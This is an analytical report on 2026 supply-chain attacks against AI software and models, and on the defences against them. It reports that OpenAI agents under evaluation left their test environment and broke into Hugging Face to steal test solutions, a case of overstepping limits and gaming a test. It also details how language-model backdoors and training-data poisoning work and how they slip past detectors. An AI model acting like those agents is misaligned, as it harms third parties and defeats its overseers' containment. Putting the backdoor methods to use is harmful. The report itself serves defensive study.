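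Newer edits can be very small. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes an inexpensive language model that designed backdoors for three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. The best worked on up to 99.2% of triggered inputs. One edit changed 6,144 numbers out of 1.24 billion, or about one in 200,000, and routine benchmarks didn't reveal it. But some edits that looked clean on Yelp reviews caused errors of about 9 to 11 percentage points on film reviews, so testing on a wider range of text could have exposed them.

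These changes matter more when a model can act. *SilentCall* (2026) considers a model that runs as an agent on the user's own computer and can execute commands. Users often check each command at first, then approve them automatically because the model keeps working correctly. A backdoor could then insert a harmful command among the useful ones. The attacker would be able to run code on the victim's machine, as with a malicious package, but through a file that no malware scanner would flag.

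Uploading a malicious copy of an open model does not change GPT or Claude. An attacker needs access to the developer's training run or training data to alter those models.

### Poisoning the training data

The second of these requires no break-in, because developers collect much of their training data from the public web. Researchers used to think an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. In 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues).

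The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. They measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

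The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference to the attack's success.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If poisoning required 0.1% of the data, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. An attacker can easily put 250 pages on the web but would find it harder to get them past a developer's filters and into the final dataset. Even so, earlier work cited by Souly and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, equal to about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

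The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor when the researchers fine-tuned models that others had already trained. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely weakened the backdoor. The model still refused when the phrase after a request only resembled the trigger, so ordinary safety tests would probably have missed the problem.

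Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors. The Mercor breach is worrying not only because secrets were lost, but because the thieves who copied its files might also have been able to change some of the data it supplied to frontier developers. Nobody has reported that they did, and Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied the feasibility of this kind of attack less than that of poisoning through the web.

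These experiments fall well short of backdooring a frontier model. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, and one that makes an agent leak passwords in certain situations might need many more examples. After the first stage of training, developers also train their models to be helpful and safe, and the study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive that. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. An attacker also couldn't test the result until the developer released the model, often many months later.

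The finding removes one reason for confidence, which was that a frontier model's very large training set would dilute a small amount of poisoned data. Dilution did not protect models of up to 13 billion parameters, and there is no obvious size at which it should start to.

### Finding a backdoor

If you don't know the trigger, you have to search an enormous number of phrases. A five-word trigger from a 10,000-word vocabulary could be any of 10²⁰ combinations. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, describes a harder case, in which some test models misbehaved only when one phrase appeared in the operator's instructions and another in the user's message. Trying one phrase at a time would never set them off.

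Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has a model generate text freely and looks for recurring fragments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. It mainly looks for fixed phrases and can miss a trigger that depends on context.

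*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an example of this weakness. The backdoor in its test model responded to people who talked obsessively about a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced freely was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The experiment tried only the first step of Microsoft's method on a single model, and the paper proposes a competing method. Still, a clever attacker could well choose a trigger of this kind.

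Another approach is to inspect the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in clean models. The first version of the detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, apparently because they had learned at a slower rate than the ones used for comparison. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the run. But six is a very small sample, and a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of getting all six right.

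*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) started with even fewer models, three with backdoors and five without. Its scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" and, during development, flagged a harmless tutorial on text encoding. The paper doesn't claim to establish a general error rate.

Detectors can also monitor a model while people use it. Researchers have trained simple detectors, called probes, to recognise from a model's internal activity that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a probe that had a more than 99% chance of scoring a random triggered case higher than a random normal one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion parameters. Both results come from studies of backdoors in a controlled setting, whereas a developer looking for somebody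 else's backdoor wouldn't know whether there was one.

False alarms are a bigger problem for this method because a detector has to judge every message. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a detector on models that write by filling in blanks, and the detector wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of harmless prompts. At that rate, a service that handles a million harmless messages a day would get at least 52,000 false alarms, too many for staff to read. It could instead check the flagged messages automatically or refuse them.

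A frontier developer has some advantages over a stranger who downloads a model, because it can search its training data and compare the finished model with versions saved earlier in training. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* also recommends keeping signed records of who changed the weights and when, which should reveal a direct edit. These records wouldn't reveal poisoned data, because the developer would have trained on it and signed the result itself.

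None of these detectors has a published error rate for a frontier model. Most of the tests used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and backdoors the researchers had made themselves, so the high detection rates may not hold for larger models with backdoors planted by an unknown attacker.

### What the lack of known cases means

In the attacks from torchtriton in 2022 to Microsoft's Agent Framework in November 2026, no victim or investigator has reported that attackers stole or altered a frontier model. It may not have happened, since the malware mostly looked for credentials and criminals would have trouble selling the weights. It may also have happened without anyone noticing, because copying a model leaves the original in place, or a company may have discovered the loss and kept quiet to avoid frightening its investors.

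How much the silence tells us depends on who the attacker would have been. Let q be the chance we would give to a theft having happened before considering the silence, and d the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Once we take the silence into account, the chance becomes:

q × (1 − d) / (1 − q × d)

Suppose the chance that a theft has happened, before considering the lack of any public report, is 10% (q). A criminal gang has to advertise to sell what it steals, and TeamPCP advertised even Mistral's customer-service software. If the chance that a gang's theft would have become public (d) is therefore 80%, the lack of a report reduces the chance of a theft to about 2%. A government would keep the weights to itself and have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. If d is only 10% for a government, the chance of a theft is still about 9%. These numbers are invented, but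 a theft by criminals is more likely to become public than one by a state, so we can be fairly confident that criminals haven't stolen a frontier model through a public package, and much less confident that states haven't.

Tampering with a model is even harder to rule out, because an attacker can leave a backdoor unused for years. If the trigger is rare enough, even the developer may never see the backdoor activate.

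## Whether AI is making these attacks cheaper

An attack can become worth making because it takes less work, even if what it steals is worth no more. Two developments in 2026 could have reduced the work. In May, TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, gave away the source code of its worm. AI agents also carried out two attacks. Agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and an agent published malicious models on the company's hub in November.

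### A free worm and a prize for using it

TeamPCP put the code on GitHub on 12 May under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. GitHub soon removed it, but others had already copied it. Datadog Security Labs obtained a copy and called it a complete, "production-grade" framework that covered nearly every technique researchers had attributed to the group.

The group promoted the worm through a $1,000 contest for the largest supply chain attack, which it ran with the criminal forum BreachForums. Gooding (2026), in *TeamPCP and BreachForums Launch $1,000 Contest for Supply Chain Attacks*, explains that entrants could combine the downloads of several small packages instead of hijacking a popular one. She thinks the prize is too small to attract skilled attackers, who could sell the same access for far more, but large enough to attract reckless ones. TeamPCP also had reason to want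 imitators because, according to SecurityWeek, their attacks make its own harder to recognise.

The first imitator appeared within days. The Hacker News' *Four Malicious npm Packages Deliver Infostealers and Phantom Bot DDoS Malware* (2026) describes an npm package called "chalk-tempalte" that contained the worm almost unchanged, except that it sent the stolen data to the imitator's server. The package had 825 downloads. The same account had uploaded three other packages with different malware, and two of those had slightly more downloads, so the free worm had not extended this attacker's reach.

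Larger attacks followed, but it is often unclear who was responsible. Within an hour on 19 May, somebody published malicious versions of hundreds of packages, many of them from AntV, a family of charting libraries. Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* attributes the attack to imitators with high confidence, whereas TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* and Pluto Security attribute it to TeamPCP itself.

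A worm called Miasma appeared in June, and SafeDep's *Miasma* (2026) describes it as derived from TeamPCP's worm. It first hit the software company Red Hat's packages, according to getcommit.dev. Intel 471 reports that someone published Miasma's source code too, on 9 June. IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* calls ChainDrop, the worm that spread through npm in August, another variant. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that an already documented version turned up in four npm releases in September after a 111-day gap, and that npm's malware scanning missed it. In October the worm was in the company Tensorlake's official package, according to *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026).

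| When | Attack | Size | Did the attacker need the published code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | chalk-tempalte | 1 package, 825 downloads | Yes |
| 19 May | AntV | 639 versions of 323 packages | Disputed |
| June | Miasma | 132 packages on npm and PyPI by 8 June | Probably |
| August | ChainDrop | 444 packages, 1,381 versions | Possibly |
| September | Unnamed | 4 releases | No, since anyone can copy finished malware from an infected package |
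| October | Tensorlake | The official package | Unclear |

All six attacks used the worm or a descendant of it, but TeamPCP could have carried out some of them with its own copy. Only chalk-tempalte clearly depended on the worm's publication, though Miasma probably did too.

Free malware also saves an attacker only part of the work. An imitator still has to find a way into a popular project. The person behind chalk-tempalte had the worm but no hijacked account, and had to rely on people mistyping the name of a package. ChainDrop's attackers had taken over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a popular storage library, and the packages they infected together had more than two billion downloads a month. TeamPCP had also prepared its servers well in advance. The security firm Hunt.io, cited by The Hacker News (2026), found that two of them were active in November 2025 and that the group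 then left them idle to build up a clean history.

In the earlier invented example, breaking into a library's build pipeline cost a criminal group $80,000, and the group lost $60,000 on average. If $10,000 of that cost was for writing the malware, a free worm would still leave the group with an average loss of $50,000. But a worm also spreads to packages that the attackers never broke into. If this tripled the payoff from $100,000 to $300,000, the group would gain $30,000 on average. A free worm may therefore encourage attacks more by increasing the number of victims than by saving attackers the work of programming.

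### Did AI write the worm?

TeamPCP left a message with the code: "Is it vibe coded? Yes. Does it work? Let results speak." Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI model in ordinary language and letting the model write it. Xakep reports the claim, but the group is its only source. TeamPCP likes to taunt the security industry and might enjoy suggesting that it beat the industry with little effort.

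TeamPCP seems to have worked quickly. According to Pluto Security, a member said in a 9 May interview that the group spent about half a month before its second wave of attacks waiting for attention to fade and experimenting with new malware. AI may be why it took so little time, but nobody knows how long the group would have needed without it.

The imitators saved money because TeamPCP gave the worm's code away, and they would have saved just as much whether AI or people wrote it. AI could have helped them adapt the worm, but the person behind chalk-tempalte hardly changed it.

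People had also built and copied such worms before the code was freely available. The first worm in this family hit npm in September 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge*. In February 2026, other attackers imitated it in the 19 npm packages that included fake versions of Claude Code. The Hacker News reports that their malware had a feature that used an AI model to rewrite its code so that scanners would not recognise it. The attackers had switched the feature off, so it had not rewritten the copies that researchers found.

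Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that the ChainDrop worm recorded its changes to other people's projects under the author name "claude". This is not evidence that Claude wrote the worm. The name was probably a disguise, because many developers let AI assistants change their code and would not find it suspicious.

### An agent that exposed its own operator

The evidence that AI did the work is much better for a campaign on Hugging Face in November 2026. JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the malware, according to ThreatRoundup. On 24 November, a new account published a credential stealer disguised as an adapted version of Meta's Llama model.

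Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test set off the malware on the machine the agent was running on. The malware posted that machine's secrets to a Hugging Face repository, as its operator had intended it to do with victims' secrets. The leaked secrets included the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and the agent's list of tasks. In its report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, JFrog used them to identify the agent as ARTEX, a hacking system that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was also operating a phishing server.

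The agent then uploaded nine faulty repositories to test another way of running code. Five hours after publishing the first fake model, it published a second with code but no weights, which the hub's checks didn't flag. Hugging Face removed all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data stolen from a real victim.

The agent made two versions and nine tests within a day, which suggests that an agent can produce malicious models quickly. The cost of the models is unknown. JFrog hasn't identified the person directing the agent, so nobody knows how many hours that person spent on the campaign or how much they paid the reseller that supplied access to GPT-5.4.

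The agent was not very competent. A careful attacker would have tested the malware on a machine without secrets and not named one of the files "modeling_evil.py". But human attackers also make mistakes. TeamPCP's LiteLLM malware used up all the memory on victims' computers. The agent also improved during the day, since its second model avoided the pickle files that scanners check.

An agent's incompetence may not matter much if each attempt is cheap enough. If an attempt cost $10 and a success were worth $100,000, any success rate above one in 10,000 would more than cover the cost. The risk of punishment could still make such attempts a bad idea. This agent published its operator's passwords, which may help the police find that person. An operator who runs thousands of attempts risks the same exposure each time.

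### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July, far more capable agents broke into Hugging Face without being sent by a criminal. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with ExploitGym when they left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) calls the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

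The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then used credentials they found to reach other internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered any public models, datasets or applications, and it checked that its published software was clean. Users who downloaded models that week therefore seem to have been safe.

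Hugging Face noticed the break-in when a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several warning signs. The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules for what its servers may run. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so this change suggests that Hugging Face thought it had reacted too slowly.

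The agents' persistence is the best evidence that AI can make an attack cheaper. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from a period of four and a half days. That is an average of one every 22 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. At one minute per action, a person would have needed more than seven 40-hour weeks to take as many, though a skilled person would have wasted fewer steps.

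Hugging Face concluded that such tools lower the cost of a broad and patient attack. That is plausible, because an agent can keep trying after a person would have given up or run out of money. But OpenAI was running its own models on its own computers. A criminal group might have to pay a great deal for the same number of attempts, if it could get models that good at all. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack was new only in its speed and autonomy, and that ordinary precautions, such as short-lived credentials with few permissions, still apply.

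The agents' motive is a bigger problem for the payoff argument than their cost. Hugging Face believes the agents worked out that it might host the solutions to the test, and broke in to steal them instead of solving the problems. The company inferred this from records of the agents' actions, so it may have some details wrong. But there is no sign that the agents tried to sell anything or demand a ransom.

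A forecast based on what criminals can earn would not have predicted this attack. The agents were trying to get a better test result and could not be sent to prison. People at OpenAI could have faced consequences, but they hadn't decided to attack anyone. The number of similar attacks will depend on how many capable agents companies test and how well they contain them. AI's growth could therefore lead to more attacks even if nobody will pay for stolen weights or keys.

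This is also one of the clearest cases of an attacker choosing a target because of AI. If Hugging Face's account is right, the agents chose the company because it hosts models and test data, whereas most thieves who use the hub have wanted passwords or free web hosting.

### What AI does for defenders

The same abilities help defenders, and Hugging Face provides one of the few measurements of how much. It gave AI agents more than 17,000 recorded events and asked them to reconstruct the attack. They finished in hours, and the company says this work usually takes days.

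Hugging Face first tried to investigate an AI agent-driven attack with commercial models from frontier developers, but the models' safety rules blocked requests that contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* describes programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their most capable hacking models for approved users, many of them defenders. These programmes could give defenders a head start, but only those who are approved before an attack begins.

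AI can also find flaws before criminals do. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that companies use to fetch and store packages. According to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, JFrog later fixed eight flaws that it credited OpenAI with finding. These fixes protect every company that installs the update, but a criminal with an equally good model could have found the same flaws and kept them secret.

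Improvements in detecting malicious files are harder to attribute to AI. The Next Web reports that JFrog's scanning removed 96% of the false alarms about malicious models on Hugging Face. In the earlier invented example, where a scanner found 500 real attacks and raised 3,000 false alarms, that would leave 120 false alarms, so about four in five flagged models would be real attacks. But better rules could have achieved this reduction without AI, and the scanner still looks for known patterns. An automated monitoring tool also alerted Elastic to ChainDrop on 4 August, but the tool may not have used AI.

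None of these figures can be compared directly with the attackers' savings. Analysing a break-in eight times faster limits the damage, but only after the attacker has got in. Finding flaws early is more valuable because it can prevent the attack, but eight flaws in one product is a small sample for judging how often AI does this.

### Cheaper malware, but few attacks by AI

The worm is the strongest evidence that the cost of these attacks has changed. The three waves of hijacked npm packages that Databricks found came in May, June and August, the months of TeamPCP's own campaign, Miasma and ChainDrop, respectively. One family of malware was therefore behind much of the year's worst damage on npm. The dates support Trent's (2026) argument in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such worms have gone from novel to ordinary.

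There is less evidence that many more people are carrying out attacks. In May, security firms predicted a surge of imitators, but the only one that certainly used the free code reached fewer than a thousand downloads. Miasma is probably a second. There may be others, but they are hard to count because TeamPCP shared its worm.

So far, there are only a few cases of attacks by AI agents. One agent stole only from its own operator, and the others belonged to a company that was testing them. No case yet shows a criminal using an agent to hijack a popular AI package and making money from it. But GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and an agent good enough to get into Hugging Face in July could become affordable to criminals once free models catch up.

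Lower costs wouldn't give attackers a particular reason to target AI projects. A free worm or a cheap agent works as well against a library for building websites, so attacks on all kinds of software would increase, and the share aimed at AI projects could stay the same.

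## Whether defences are keeping up

Attacks that are easier to carry out matter less if fewer of them succeed. AI developers now have a safer file format for models, scanners that look for malicious models, short-lived publishing credentials, and tools that refuse newly published packages. Each stops some attacks, but attackers or researchers have found ways past most of them.

### The slow retreat of pickle

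Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022, but many popular models still use pickle. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% still held a pickle file in March 2025. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower figure, 9.3%, but covered only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Most people who publish a new model therefore seem to avoid pickle, while older pickle files stay online and in use. There are popular exceptions among the new models, including a pickle file from OpenAI that had 7.2 million downloads a month.

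The switch to safetensors blocks only attacks that rely on pickle. In 2026, the attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter, the cryptocurrency miners and the poisoned GGUF files all got people or AI agents to run code without using pickle.

### Loading only what a model needs

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used its restricted pickle reader by default. This is much safer than plain pickle, but the reader's short list of permitted functions rules out some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 15.4% contained a model the reader would not load. Some libraries avoid the problem by switching the protection off. One is flair, a text-analysis library, whose users may not know it is off.

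PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate list of allowed functions for each machine-learning library. It analyses the library's source code to find which kinds of objects its models contain, then lists the functions needed to rebuild them. When a user opens a model, PickleBall blocks every other function. A model that recognises names in text may need a function that rebuilds one of its layers, but it doesn't need one that starts another program.

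In a test, PickleBall blocked all 84 models labelled malicious and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 was actually harmless. They also point out that PickleBall refused 36 of the test's 51 models from YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. Users who can't open a model they need may go back to unrestricted loading, so refusing harmless models is a security problem.

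### Why scanners miss attacks and flag harmless models

Many scanners check model files against a list of forbidden functions, such as those that run system commands. No such list can be complete, because a pickle file can call almost any function in any library on the user's computer, and a function with a harmless name may call a dangerous one internally. Programmers also keep writing new libraries and changing old ones, so the list is always out of date.

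In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best of four scanners missed 89% of them. They also found 22 ways in which five machine-learning frameworks can end up loading pickle data. All the scanners missed 19 of these. They reported their findings to the companies and projects concerned, so some of these gaps may have closed since.

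Two tests from 2026 give very different results for the same tools. Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless models. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun used 3,000 of each and designed the malicious ones to avoid detection.

| Tool | Malicious models caught, Qin | Harmless models flagged, Qin | Malicious models caught, Pradhan | Harmless models flagged, Pradhan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
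| PickleScan | 100% | 28.7% | 0% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 91.6% | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.8% | 99.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| PyTorch's restricted reader | — | — | 68.0% | 1.8% |
| ModelTracer | — | — | 89.4% | 0% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | — | — |

A dash means the researchers did not test the tool. Qin's percentages exclude files that a tool couldn't read, which made up a fifth of the total for ModelScan.

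PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught every malicious model it could read in one test and none in the other. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose, and false-alarm rates likewise depend on which harmless models they choose. Pradhan and colleagues picked harmless models that Hugging Face's own scanners had not flagged, so PickleScan was bound to raise few false alarms.

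The attacks in *ShadowPickle* also require the victim to install an extra package or download an extra file. PyTorch's reader stopped all 2,000 malicious models in two of the three groups, but only 39 of 1,000 in the third, where the victim has to install a package made by the attacker. Someone who does that has already let the attacker's code onto the machine, so this result is weaker evidence against PyTorch's reader than it looks.

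DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, examines what a function is used for instead of relying on its name. It follows the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the result looks like the ordinary rebuilding of a model. At its false-alarm rate, DITTO would wrongly flag about 67 of the 9,544 pickle models the researchers found on the hub, few enough for people to check. But the researchers tested their own tool on their own collection, and when they replaced the language model with a cheaper one, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models.

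False alarms already make Hugging Face's warnings hard to use. Of 8,859 popular pickle models with a scan result, the hub marked about a third "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found them harmless. Users who see warnings on a third of files will probably learn to ignore them. By contrast, the practitioners whom Digregorio and colleagues surveyed tended to put too much trust in settings with reassuring names like "safe mode".

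### Publishing without a long-lived token

Many package hijackings begin with a stolen publishing token, and trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token. The maintainer tells the registry which build pipeline may release the package. At each release, the registry verifies the pipeline's identity and issues a credential that soon expires, after which it is useless to a thief.

This would have blocked the second round of attacks on Ultralytics if the project had cancelled its leftover token. It would probably have protected LiteLLM in March too, since the attackers uploaded their versions with a long-lived token.

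By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 of PyPI's more than 700,000 projects used trusted publishing. Slides on Speaker Deck by a security engineer at the Python Software Foundation list five other registries that offer it, including npm. Maintainers' accounts are harder to steal than they were, because more than 52% of PyPI's active users have phishing-resistant two-factor authentication.

Trusted publishing also makes it easy to produce a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source code and build pipeline produced a package. Projects that use trusted publishing with GitHub's standard publishing tool produce these records by default, according to Sigstore. PyPI (2024) checks each record's signature at upload and rejects any record it can't verify. It introduced this rule after finding that many signatures of an older kind on the site couldn't be checked.

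Attestations work well against impostors. Someone who copies a library's name, as the torchtriton uploader did, can't produce an attestation that points to the real project's pipeline. According to the personal blog AutoDoc Security Notes, the malicious versions of axios also lacked attestations, which the project's normal releases had. But a missing attestation protects only users whose software requires one, and few packages have them. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across PyPI, npm and two other registries. The share of uploads with attestations is higher, at 17% on PyPI in 2025, probably because the projects that release most often also adopt new tools.

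### Why TanStack's malicious packages had valid records

TanStack released its packages through trusted publishing and with attestations, as security guides recommend. Attackers still published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes on 11 May 2026, all with valid attestations, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

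SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build security, explains why TanStack's attestations didn't reveal the attack. The attackers' code entered the build cache through a stranger's pull request, and the real release job loaded it. The code then took the job's temporary credential and used it to publish packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's own repository and release pipeline as the source of those packages, but they couldn't show that somebody else's code had been running in the pipeline.

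A user who checked that the packages came from the expected pipeline would have found nothing wrong. A similar check would not have helped LiteLLM's users in October, when the company's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version.

According to the SLSA project, the npm attestations on TanStack's packages reach Level 2 of its standard, not Level 3 as some reports said. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires that one build can't tamper with another's cache and that the code in a build can't reach the signing credentials. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is sound because the attack depended on breaking these two rules. Fewer projects will benefit from Level 3, though, because on GitHub they have to hand their builds to a shared workflow and trust whoever controls it.

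Other checks could have caught the attack. Both jobs that published the malware ended with an error, so an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have gone off within minutes. Rebuilding each package from its source code on a separate machine would also have exposed the poisoned version, because the two builds would not match. But *Reproducibility is Not Enough* found that between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, have no valid link to their source code, which makes them hard to rebuild.

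### Waiting before installing

Users can avoid many hijacked packages by setting their computers to install only versions that are at least a day old, because registries often remove malicious versions of popular packages within hours.

Most of the best-known attacks would have failed against anyone who waited a day.

| Attack | Exposure window | Would ending long-lived tokens have stopped it? | Would a one-day wait have avoided it? |
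|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Up to five days | No | No, but a seven-day wait would |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, December 2024 | About 12 hours | No | Yes |
| axios, March 2026 | Under 3 hours | Probably | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Probably | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Several hours | No | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | No | Yes |
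| Agent Framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes, then about 8 | Unclear | Yes |

Waiting a week before installing new code would not suit users like the victims of the torchtriton attack. They had installed PyTorch's nightly version, and people who choose nightly versions want the latest code and won't wait that long.

Waiting could also discourage attackers, which would make the companies that don't wait safer too. In the earlier invented example, a break-in that reached 300 companies worth $1,000 each gained the criminals $20,000 on average. If a quarter of those companies waited long enough to avoid the malware, the payoff would fall from $300,000 to $225,000 and the criminals would lose $10,000 on average.

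William Woodruff named the idea "dependency cooldowns" in 2025. Willison (2026) lists seven installers, including npm and pip, that added a waiting period between September 2025 and April 2026. At first pip accepted only a fixed date, which users had to keep changing, but a later version let them set a number of days.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool. Only 135 of them, or 9%, had adopted a waiting period by the end of April 2026, ten months after it became available. Seven days was the most common choice. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checker, so few maintainers seem to have thought of it themselves. One project had mistyped the setting's name, so its waiting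 period did not take effect.

This is why defaults matter more than optional settings. In July, GitHub made Dependabot wait three days by default, which probably protected more projects than had ever chosen a delay. GitHub also plans a review period before npm packages become available, according to devtake. That would move the wait to the registry and cover people who never change a setting.

The main drawback of waiting to install updates is that security fixes arrive late too. In 2025 PyPI dealt with 92% of malware reports within 24 hours and needed up to four days for the rest. If people reported malware as soon as it appeared, a one-day wait would avoid 92% of it and a four-day wait would avoid all of it, but the longer wait would leave known flaws open for four times as long. In practice a one-day wait would avoid less than 92%, because PyPI starts counting when it receives a report.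 A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary updates but install urgent security fixes at once, as Dependabot's designers intended, though an attacker might then try to pass malware off as an urgent fix.

Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the malware. Security firms download and examine new packages without relying on them, so they could still find malware if everyone waited a week. An outside researcher spotted the TanStack attack within about 20 minutes. But users would no longer catch attacks on the first day, as one did with the March attack on LiteLLM when their computer froze. Malware that does nothing suspicious for its first week could also outlast the wait.

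### What a signature on a model proves

Waiting periods apply to packages, so they don't delay model downloads from Hugging Face. For models, the nearest equivalent to attestations is cryptographic signing, which lets users check that a file is the one its publisher released.

Signing models would be most useful if an intruder took over the hub. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to check for itself that nobody had altered any public models. If publishers had signed their models, users could have checked the files without relying on the hub, because an intruder who replaced a file could not have forged the publisher's signature.

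A signature would have been less help against the fake Privacy Filter. The attackers could have put a valid signature of their own on the upload, and users would have had to know that the signature should be OpenAI's and notice that it wasn't. A signature would have been no help against Mir2k, who published GGUF files containing a trojan, because Mir2k legitimately owned the account used to publish them.

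A signature also cannot show that the weights are harmless, because a model that contained a backdoor when the publisher signed it will still pass verification. Very few publishers sign their models in any case.

### What the law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect their products' security. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about the problem and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A company that ships an AI product containing a hijacked library may therefore have to report it.

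The people who run the shared infrastructure have lighter duties. A registry or hub does not take on a manufacturer's responsibility for other people's software just by hosting it on an open repository. Volunteers who publish free libraries outside any business are exempt, and non-profit foundations that support open-source projects face fewer obligations and no fines.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks and to report serious incidents.

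These duties are unlikely to stop malware from spreading, because registries removed most of the malicious packages in the table in much less than 24 hours. They might help victims replace stolen keys sooner. They could also make a frontier developer less likely to keep quiet about a stolen model, although the reports go to the authorities and may never be made public.

### Faster detection, but not clearly less harm

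In the attacks on AI packages that went through PyPI, the exposure window has shrunk from days in 2022 to 12 hours in 2024 and 31 minutes in November 2026. In another recent case, attackers controlled Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, for only 18 minutes, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*. The trend is encouraging, but these attacks were on software that many people watch. Malware in an obscure package may last much longer, and these figures can't include attacks that nobody has noticed.

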